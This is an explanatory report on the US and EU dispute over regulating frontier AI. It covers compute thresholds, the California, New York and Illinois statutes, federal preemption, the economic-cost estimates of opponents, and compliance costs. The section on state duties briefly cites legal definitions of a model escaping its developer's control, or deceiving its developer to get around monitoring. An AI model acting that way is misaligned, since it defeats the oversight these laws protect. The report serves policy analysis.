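# Deregulation or government oversight of frontier AI: the economic-value argument and its critics

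## The dispute and the rules it is about

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models write software, answer questions on almost any subject and carry out long tasks. Few companies can pay for the computers and staff they need. The best-known frontier developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and DeepSeek is one of several rivals in China.

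A law needs a more precise test than "most capable", and legislators have mostly chosen the computing power used in training. Under a compute threshold, a law covers any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. American statutes set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a figure that goes back to a 2023 executive order by President Biden. The European Union sets its heavier duties at 10^25, which covers many more models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models were above 10^26 operations and about fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers seldom publish the figure, so the count probably misses some.

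Computing power is an appealing test because a developer can work out before training starts whether a model will fall under the law. But it can be a poor guide to danger. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, performed well on a reported training budget of about $6 million, though its full development seems to have cost much more. Governor Gavin Newsom had already argued in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that small, specialized models might prove as dangerous as large ones, and that a rule aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security".

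### What the two camps dispute

Opponents of binding rules argue that the rules destroy economic value. They say a developer that must write reports, run tests and hire auditors has less to spend on research, products that wait for paperwork reach customers late, and investors move their money to places with lighter rules. They add that differing state laws make this worse, because one company must obey all of them. The Trump administration has held this position throughout its second term, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". Industry groups such as the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress have also held it, and both opposed California's 2025 bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

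Critics reply that the costs are small, or that the available studies measure them badly, and that early, flexible oversight protects markets as well as the public. They argue that a serious accident would cost developers and their customers far more than a reporting duty does. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois made a version of this case when he signed his state's law in July 2026, saying that guardrails could "benefit both industry and the public" and that without them a handful of companies could push costs onto ordinary people (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026).

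Many people and companies fit neither camp. OpenAI called for government licensing of powerful models in 2023 and then resisted California's 2024 bill (Matt Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and signed a lighter one a year later. Anthropic proposed a law that would bind only the largest developers. The AI Action Plan criticizes red tape but also calls for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Much of the dispute is therefore about which rules to adopt, how burdensome they should be, and which level of government should set them.

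### The duties that recur

Four duties appear in all nine frameworks that CSIS compared, which include state bills, the European code for AI models and voluntary commitments by companies. A developer must write a safety framework explaining how it handles the most serious risks of its models, and must publish it, usually with the right to redact trade secrets and security details. It must also assess each model's dangerous capabilities and reduce the dangers it finds, for example by blocking certain requests or protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

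The American statutes leave the substance of the framework to the company. They list topics it must cover, ten in California, such as the capability levels that would trigger extra safeguards and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. Justine Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither state explicitly prescribes particular tests. Under the statutes, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty. Letting companies write their own standards keeps the burden down, but it also allows them to set undemanding ones.

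California, New York and Illinois all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

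Through incident reports, the authorities learn what goes wrong after the documents are written. The three states use the same short list of reportable events: harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that kills or injures someone; theft of or tampering with model weights, but only if it kills or injures someone; and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

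Legislators disagree most about outside audits. Supporters argue that companies should not "grade their own homework", as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio put it. The practical objection is that few firms yet know how to audit a frontier developer. In July 2025, a California Assembly committee proposed yearly audits starting in 2030, to give such firms time to appear, but the final law dropped the requirement. New York's legislators also removed an audit requirement from their bill, while Illinois kept one.

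### From SB 1047 to the Illinois law

The figures for the three state laws come from the statutes: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The figures for the vetoed California bill come from the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, titled *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), and from the law firm Pillsbury's description of the bill's penalties.

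| Rule | Status | Models and developers it covers | Deadline for incident reports | Outside review | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | 72 hours | Yearly audit | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 days | Optional | $1 million per violation |
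| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | Optional | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | Yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three enacted laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

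SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have regulated both the training and the release of AI models. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, strong cybersecurity and the ability to halt training and shut down every copy under its control. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable mass casualties or comparable harm, and it could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check on their customers. The bill would also have covered anyone who retrained an existing frontier model at a cost of more than $10 million and with at least 3×10^25 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

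He signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year later. The new bill followed the advice of an expert group he had convened in the meantime, which recommended transparency and protection for whistleblowers. It dropped the earlier bill's audits, shutdown duty, ban on risky releases and requirement for safeguards before training. A large developer must publish its framework, review it every year and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. With each new model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on matters such as intended uses, and a large developer must add a summary of its risk assessments. The report may appear on the day of release, and no official has to approve it. SB 53 gives the state no power to hold back a product, so any delay it causes must come from preparing documents.

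SB 53 sets much lower maximum penalties than SB 1047 would have. Under SB 1047, the maximum would have risen with the amount spent on computing. A developer that had spent $100 million would have faced up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and a developer that had spent $1 billion would have faced up to $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and a negligible share for the largest developers. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit by the attorney general would also hurt a company, but the fine alone gives a rich company little reason to change a product.

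New York also moved from a strict bill to a weaker law. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act set penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same sums that SB 1047 would have set for a $100 million model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of changes. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment she signed on March 27, 2026 removed the ban, adopted California's definitions and cut the penalties to a tenth, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Unlike California's law, the amended act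 lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, write detailed rules. It also requires large developers to file a statement of ownership and contacts and to share the cost of the office.

Illinois added an audit requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the state's transparency rules and its own framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, if necessary on the company's premises and under confidentiality terms. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The statute does not require the auditor to judge whether a model is safe.

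Commentators disagree about whether these laws form a patchwork, meaning differing state laws that one company must obey at the same time. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to the three statutes, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds a common regulatory model taking shape. The statutes' core duties fit the second reading better, because the definitions match almost word for word and one framework could probably serve all three states. The remaining differences are limited. Two states require separate filings and fees, one requires an audit, and the deadline is either 15 days or 72 hours, which a company can handle by always using the shorter. The patchwork objection is stronger when applied to future laws, since Michigan and Massachusetts have bills of their own and nothing obliges them to copy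 the existing model.

As of early December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of these state laws in force. Any measurement of what American frontier AI rules cost is therefore based on at most eleven months under one light statute.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, calls these systems general-purpose AI models and has applied duties to their providers since August 2025. The basic tier starts at about 10^23 operations and requires technical documentation and a copyright policy. The heavier tier starts at 10^25 operations and also covers smaller models that the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, decides pose a systemic risk. Providers in that tier, whatever their revenue, must evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

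The Act states these duties in broad terms, and the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models gives the details. Companies may sign this voluntary code to show how they comply. According to CSIS, signatories accept outside evaluation of their models, except when a model is similar to one already judged safe enough or when no suitable expert is available. They must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. The code also addresses risks that no American statute covers, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

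The fines are also much larger. Article 101 of the Act allows fines on these providers of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the ceiling is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The European regime that opponents of regulation point to covers more models and more risks than any American law, and its fines are big enough to matter to a large company.

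### Federal policy in Washington

Congress has passed no frontier AI law, so the federal government has mostly argued about whether to preempt state laws, meaning to override them with a federal law on the same subject. In the first half of 2025, Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation as part of a budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, but dropped the moratorium. New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill during that debate.

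President Trump instead issued an executive order in December 2025, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, so its effect on state laws depends on lawsuits and funding limits. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations for a light-touch national framework that would preempt existing and future state laws, which Congress would have to enact. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the state may accept equivalent federal incident reporting in place of its own. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it includes comparable audits.

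That condition is central to the preemption dispute. A single federal rule as strict as the states' would remove duplicate filings and keep the protections. A federal law that overrode the states' rules and put little in their place would remove the protections too. The economic argument about duplicate costs supports only the strict federal rule.

Events in the spring of 2026 moved the administration slightly toward oversight. In April Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then spoke of a possible order requiring models with serious security implications to be "proven safe" before release. Under the order that followed in June, companies may choose to give the government access to a model before launch, and they face no penalty if they decline. Meanwhile,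 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Also in June, the government used export controls to bar foreign citizens from two Anthropic models, a far blunter step than anything in the state laws. As of December 2026, several bills that would create a federal regulator are pending in Congress.

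## The argument that regulation destroys economic value

Opponents of the state laws and the federal bills now before Congress rely largely on one economic argument. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, comes closest to stating it in full. In its strongest form, the argument has five steps.

1. AI will add a very large amount of value. Writers at the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, say that AI already adds over $400 billion to the American economy and expect $4.4 trillion by 2030. The Cato essay gives a wide range of forecasts, from 1% of US gross domestic product (GDP) over the next decade to 15%.
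2. Rules raise costs, delay releases and discourage new companies. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, report that a third of small businesses would scale down their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like those in Colorado and California. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that large companies can afford to obey many state laws at once, while startups face "an insurmountable barrier to entry".
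3. Small losses grow into large ones. Joshua Levine, in the Cato Institute paper *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), locates the long-run cost in products and inventions that never appear. The arithmetic of growth supports him. An economy that grows at 1.9% a year instead of 2% is about 3% smaller after thirty years.
4. Rivals, above all China, gain what the United States loses. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes both in order to criticize them. The Hoover writers put it in one sentence: "Overregulation would slow growth while others raced ahead."
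5. Rules should therefore wait for proven harm. The Cato essay says that the push to make AI safe by regulation "pits speculative fears against the tangible and growing benefits of the technology", and that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection can handle much of the downside. President Trump acted on a similar view in January 2025, when he rescinded President Biden's order on AI and called its requirements "onerous".

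The third step is the hardest to answer, because nobody can point to a medicine or a company that a rule prevented. Legislators will face the victims of an accident they allow but will probably never hear about a useful product they block. Levine asks them to correct for this by treating the risks of regulation with the same suspicion as the risks of technology.

### Who pays for each side

Both sides raised large sums for the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, which wants rapid development and light federal rules, is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $12.5 million in February 2026, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks political money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million, then dropped a plan to give another $25 million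 after OpenAI employees protested. The rival network, Public First, campaigns for stricter rules. Anthropic gave Public First's parent organization $20 million, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money in elections.

Public First, which favors regulation, spent slightly more than Leading the Future. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. CNBC's tally of federal filings up to October 20, summarized in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, gives about $39 million and $34 million. In the most expensive race, a Democratic primary in New York City, Public First's network spent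 about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him. Bores lost. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe districts. These figures exclude what companies spent on lobbying.

The donors to Leading the Future have a financial interest in how AI is regulated. Its venture capitalist donors own shares in AI companies, and OpenAI must obey state AI laws. The network asks for a "national regulatory framework", which the news outlet NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for blocking the enforcement of those laws. Money spent to stop or weaken a federal bill also tends to achieve more than money spent to pass one, because a bill must pass both houses and avoid a veto.

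Anthropic has an interest too. It already publishes a safety framework, so a law that requires one costs it little and may cost a less prepared rival more. The Cato essay argues more generally that large incumbents support rules whose cost they can absorb and newcomers cannot. This only partly fits Anthropic, since the state laws put their heavier duties on companies of its size and exempt small ones. Audit firms would also profit from laws such as Illinois's. Nobody outside the networks can list all the beneficiaries, because Public First's parent organization and Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, do not have to name their donors.

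### What a full account would contain

An estimate has to stand on its method, whoever paid for it. The argument makes a claim about net value, which has four parts:

Net value of a rule = H − C − D − I

A rule destroys value when its combined costs exceed the harm it prevents. Those costs are the expense of compliance, the value lost because products reach users late, and the value of the products and companies that never appear because of the rule.

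H is the expected harm a rule prevents, calculated as the fall in the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If a rule cuts the chance of a $1 trillion accident over ten years from 2% to 1%, it avoids $10 billion of expected harm, even if no accident would have happened without it. H excludes harm that existing law would have prevented, so an opponent of the rule can accept that AI causes harm and still put H near zero. That position is more convincing for biased lending, which older statutes already forbid, than for a model that escapes its developer's control.

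The three costs overlap. If a startup gives up because its product would launch too late, an analyst should count the loss under D or I, not both. A fixed yearly bill for paperwork lowers income by about the same amount each year, and a three-month delay moves the gains back by three months. Only a lasting fall in the rate of invention produces the growing losses of the third step, so that step depends mainly on I, the hardest of the four to measure.

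### How analysts reached the published figures

Levine argues in his paper that regulation puts part of AI's economic value at risk, but he does not estimate how much. He cites a projection by Goldman Sachs and other financial institutions that AI could raise world GDP by 2% to 10%. As evidence of regulation's effect, he compares Europe with the United States. The seven largest American technology companies are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the European Union, and in 2023 venture capital investment in startups was 165% greater in the United States. He calls the EU's regulatory approach "a key culprit".

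These gaps are real, but they cannot show what AI rules cost. The investment figure predates the EU's AI Act, so only older laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), could have contributed to it. Europe also differs in many ways besides regulation. Abiri, drawing on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, gives more weight to Europe's fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labor markets.

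The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says that under strict AI rules the state would lose $38 billion in output every year for a decade, along with 54,000 jobs a year and 1.4% of average wages. Its analysts used OG-USA, an open-source model of the American economy, and assumed that regulatory burdens would make businesses 1% less efficient and workers less productive, with the largest losses among high earners. They did not derive the 1% from any particular law or from data on compliance. The model can estimate the effects of such a loss, but it cannot show whether AI rules would cause one, which is the point in dispute.

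*Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025) estimates the effects of an actual law, Colorado's 2024 act on AI systems that help make "consequential decisions" about people, such as whether to hire them, lend to them or treat them. The researchers wrote it for the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado research group that promotes free enterprise. Its best-known result is a loss of roughly 40,000 jobs and almost $7 billion in output in 2030. To get this, they modelled a 1% rise in production costs in six industries, including finance, housing and healthcare, using a commercial model of regional economies called REMI. They chose 1% partly because they had little data and partly to show that even a small burden would do serious damage. They got a much smaller estimate when they started from spending data and assumed that employers would spend up to 10% more on technology for managing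 staff. That gave a direct cost of $99.4 million and 1,480 fewer jobs in 2030, though it covers only the employment side of the law.

Their separate estimate for companies that develop AI depends heavily on the assumption that growth across the technology sector would fall by the same percentage as venture funding. They began with a study of venture capital in Europe after the GDPR, which found a fall of at least 17% in weekly deals. Colorado could expect about $292 million of growth in venture investment in 2026, and a 17% cut would remove about $50 million of it. In the model, this reduced employment in 2030 by 328 jobs. With the study's larger figure, a 39.6% fall in the amount raised per deal, the loss came to 764 jobs and $143 million of GDP. The researchers then applied a cut of about 40% to the growth of Colorado's entire technology sector, a fifth of the state's economy, and the loss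 became 30,359 jobs and $5.5 billion, almost forty times as large. A study of venture deals gives no reason to expect the same percentage fall in the growth of a whole established sector.

Crenshaw and Richards extended the Colorado work nationally for the Chamber of Commerce and report that a similar law across the country could eliminate 713,000 jobs and reduce GDP by $53.7 billion by 2030. They write that the Colorado report "projects" a 1% decline in productivity, but that report uses the 1% only as a hypothetical, which Young and colleagues credit to the James Madison Institute and describe as an empirical assumption. Analysts in Florida assumed the figure in mid-2025, and that November it was presented to a national audience as a projection. The estimated losses from a 1% decline also differ widely. The Florida analysts, who added an extra loss for workers, estimated a loss of nearly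 2% of the state's output, while the Chamber's figure is about 0.15% of American GDP in 2030. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law.

The largest figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates what the federal budget would gain by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. Extra tax revenue makes up $561 billion of the total. CCIA bases this on a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion a year. It counts 17.3% of each year's gain as tax revenue, because that is the average federal share of GDP. CCIA calls the estimate conservative because it used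 the lowest of four forecasts. But it credits preemption with the entire gain, which assumes that AI would add nothing to GDP for ten years if state laws remained. CCIA claims only that state laws would push "most" of the benefits beyond the ten-year window, and it gives no evidence for that share.

The estimated loss is much smaller if state laws delay all of AI's economic gains by only three months. On CCIA's own year-by-year projection, the country would lose about $165 billion of GDP over the decade and the Treasury less than $30 billion. Losses of that size would still give opponents a serious argument against any rule that would delay AI across the whole economy.

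| Estimate | Headline figure | Harm avoided | Compliance cost | Delay cost | Innovation lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | None | Left out | Discussed without a figure | Discussed without a figure | Inferred from gaps between the US and the EU |
| James Madison Institute | $38 billion a year in Florida | Left out | Part of an assumed 1% efficiency loss | Part of the same 1% | Part of the same 1% |
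| Young and colleagues | About 40,000 jobs and $7 billion of output in Colorado in 2030 | Left out | Assumed 1% rise in costs in six industries | No separate figure | Separate estimate from venture deals after the GDPR |
| Crenshaw and Richards | 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030 | Left out | Part of an assumed 1% productivity loss | Part of the same 1% | Part of the same 1% |
| CCIA | $600 billion for the federal budget by 2035 | Left out | Part of an assumed loss of AI's whole gain | Part of the same loss | Part of the same loss |

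None of the five estimates puts a value on the harm that regulation prevents, so they cannot show that a rule destroys value on balance. A defender can fairly say that they were meant to measure costs, which legislators tend to neglect, and Young and colleagues acknowledge that theirs mostly leaves out effects on consumers.

### Whether these figures apply to frontier rules

All five publications concern AI laws in general. Colorado's act covered most employers who used AI to choose among job applicants. CCIA counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, on many subjects. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to a handful of companies that train the largest models. A hospital or coffee shop that uses one of those models has no duties under these frontier laws, so they cannot directly raise its costs by 1%.

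Developers pass their compliance costs on to customers, as deregulators point out, but the amount passed on can hardly exceed what the developers spend. A frontier rule could cause losses on the scale of the published figures only if it made developers delay or withhold their models, or slowed research itself. Opponents of frontier rules therefore need evidence of these effects, which an estimate of compliance costs across the whole economy does not provide.

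A second reply is that laws accumulate. CCIA expects each state to pass two or three AI laws a year, many of them in conflict, until adoption slows "to a crawl". That worry is reasonable with fifty legislatures, but it is not an estimate of what any one statute costs, and the three frontier laws so far hardly conflict.

The Cato Institute essay also argues that rules based on computing power favor large companies over newcomers with more efficient methods. The American thresholds should instead favor those newcomers, because a company that trains a good model with little computing power falls below them and is exempt. The objection is stronger against the EU's stricter tier, which has a lower threshold and no revenue test.

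### Building models and using them

Levine writes that the greatest threat from regulation is "inhibiting the broader diffusion" of AI, its spread through ordinary businesses. CCIA agrees that productivity grows only when workers use the tools in their daily work. If they are right, rules on the users of AI endanger more value than rules on the few companies that build the models, and the Colorado act was a more worrying kind of law than California's SB 53.

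This creates a difficulty for a popular alternative to frontier rules, regulating uses of AI and leaving the technology alone, because new duties on users would fall on the activity that produces the gains. The British government adopted that alternative in 2022, when it said in a policy paper that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself" (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). It kept costs down by relying on existing regulators and guidance. After ChatGPT appeared, concern grew in Britain that this approach was insufficient for the most advanced models. The government elected in 2024 promised to fill the gap, but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote.

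Deregulators answer that they want courts to apply existing law to harmful uses, which creates no new paperwork. They also argue that businesses can adopt only what developers release, so a rule that holds back a model affects all its users at once. This second answer is correct, but how much it matters depends on how the rule affects release dates. Levine's main example is a rule requiring approval before deployment whenever a company changes a model or uses it for a new task. The second answer applies much more strongly to the vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred some releases, than to SB 53, which cannot hold back any.

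### The race with China

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the fourth step the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He does not dispute the goal of national security but asks whether deregulation serves it. In his analysis, the belief holds only if a lead gained by moving fast lasts, oversight slows developers enough to matter, and arriving first makes a country safer even with fewer safeguards.

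On the first point, Abiri cites how quickly Chinese developers caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who change jobs. He also cites MMLU, a test of general knowledge, on which the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. That figure probably exaggerates the convergence, because the top models from both countries were by then scoring near the maximum. As of December 2026, the best openly released models are Chinese and run some months behind the strongest American ones.

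Deregulators can reply that a short lead makes every month more valuable. They also argue that a brief technical lead can bring lasting customers, since a company that has built one supplier's model into its software will find it costly to switch. Abiri mentions this argument, but he relies on test scores and costs, which do not measure customer retention. His point about how long leads last is therefore stronger against the national security claim than against the commercial one.

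The second condition concerns how much oversight slows developers, and China's experience complicates the deregulators' case. Since 2023 its government has required AI services open to the public to undergo security assessments, file with regulators and respect "core socialist values". Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, had to delay its ERNIE Bot for about six months during its assessment. Later reviews were faster, and Abiri writes that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the documents were standardized. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. Chinese companies closed most of the measured gap while these rules applied.

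The Chinese record also gives the other side some support. Beijing dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules before they took effect, apparently to support the industry, so Chinese officials also feared that strict rules would slow development. The commentary in Fortune concedes that Beijing's approach is "hardly a model of light-touch regulation" but says its advantage is that Chinese companies face one set of rules across the country. This reply is plausible, but it does not defend the claim that the race requires light rules, since uniform rules can be strict.

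Abiri overstates his case when he calls the choice between safety and innovation false. Much of his evidence comes from environmental, financial and drug regulation, and he admits that badly designed rules can be expensive. He reports that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, raised the sector's costs by over $50 billion a year, with small banks hit hardest. His examples support a narrower conclusion, that the cost of a rule depends greatly on its design.

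On the third condition, the rapid spread of AI weakens the case for racing. If a rival can match a dangerous capability within months, the country that rushed gains only a few months' advantage. Theft can shorten that lead further. A hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology in 2023, and Meta's LLaMA model leaked online the same year. A duty to protect model weights is hard to oppose on the grounds of competition with China, because it protects the lead that deregulators want to keep. Companies left to themselves will probably spend less on this protection than the country would want. Deregulators can answer that developers already have every reason to guard their most valuable asset, but a developer counts only its own losses from a theft, not the damage to national security.

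## What compliance costs a frontier developer

A frontier developer spends money on staff, tests, documents and product changes to comply with a law. Only spending the developer would not have done otherwise counts as a cost of the law. If a company would have published a safety framework anyway, SB 53 did not cause that expense. Much of the disagreement over compliance costs is therefore about how much of the required work the leading developers were already doing.

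### What the laws add to existing practice

Most leading developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic has had one since 2023, and its endorsement of SB 53 lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar policies (Anthropic, 2025). In the bill's findings, California's legislators call such frameworks "an industry best practice" but add that some developers report too little, or too inconsistently, to protect the public (reproduced in the legal dataset *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026).

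Once a company can be sued over its safety framework, its lawyers have reason to check every promise in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation of a company's own framework. Anthropic dealt with this by writing a second document. According to its *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the new framework covers SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the older policy stays voluntary and may go further. Anthropic says that much of the new text reflects practices it had followed for years, so the extra work was probably drafting and legal review. That work will recur, because the company must review the framework every year and publish major changes within 30 days.

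OpenAI wrote a single framework to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. At least for this task, complying with three similar laws does not take three times the work. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with the GDPR.

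Transparency reports add even less to compliance costs. Leading developers already published system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, tests and risks, and New York accepts a system card that contains the required information (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Besides taking staff time, detailed reports could expose trade secrets or weaknesses, according to the R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*. Developers may black out such passages, but they must justify the redactions and keep records of them.

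Testing could be the most expensive task. SB 53 prescribes no particular test, so a company can rely on those it already runs. The EU's code of practice calls for more testing, including outside evaluation in many cases. Leading developers already had red teams (staff who attack their own company's models to find dangerous behavior), and nonprofits such as METR tested some models before release. For these companies, the code mostly means more testing and paperwork.

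The laws create more new work where companies had no existing practice. Anthropic publishes system cards when it launches a model, but SB 53 normally requires summaries of risk from internal use every three months. Incident reporting requires staff who can recognize a reportable event and file on time. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* advises companies' chief lawyers to decide for themselves what counts as "discovering" an incident, because discovery starts the deadline and the statute does not define it. Reportable events should be rare, so most of the cost comes from preparing for them.

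Whistleblower protection requires an anonymous reporting channel, notices to staff and a list of the employees the law covers. It also exposes the company to lawsuits. Once an employee shows a violation, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions, and it may have to pay the employee's legal fees.

Almost all of the cost of the Illinois audits will be new, because checking compliance and internal controls is different work from testing a model. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that auditors need demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety. The audits have no market price yet, because the requirement begins in 2028.

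This way of counting assumes that developers would have kept up their voluntary work. Alex Bores, the main author of New York's law, doubts that they would. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he describes a company that spends six months on safety testing, loses customers to a rival that spends three, and then cuts its own testing. Anthropic similarly says that SB 53 stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. If they are right, the law will cost more over time than a comparison with 2025 practice suggests, because developers will be paying for work that they would otherwise have dropped. The benefits would grow for the same reason. Supporters who call the law nearly free because it changes almost nothing should also expect little benefit from it, at least until competition starts to erode the voluntary standards.

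### Estimates of the cost

The most detailed estimate for general-purpose models comes from a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) appeared as negotiators were finishing the EU's law. Its analysts took the toughest text on the table, Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, and priced three kinds of work for each new model:

- **Internal evaluation.** Five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would work for three months on a model trained with 10^24 operations, at a cost of €362,500. Larger models would take longer.
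- **External evaluation.** Outside experts would charge $3,000 a day, and many models would need a second attempt. The cost runs from about €101,000 for a 10^24 model to €410,000 for a 10^26 one.
- **Documentation and quality management.** The analysts used a flat €360,000, based mainly on the European Commission's own 2021 impact assessment.

Total compliance costs come to about €0.8 million for the smaller model and €1.4 million for the larger. The analysts estimate that a developer would invest roughly €61 million in the smaller model and €2 billion in the larger, counting chips, other hardware, staff and energy. Compliance equals 1.34% of the investment in the smaller model and 0.07% in the larger. For GPT-4, it equals 0.22%.

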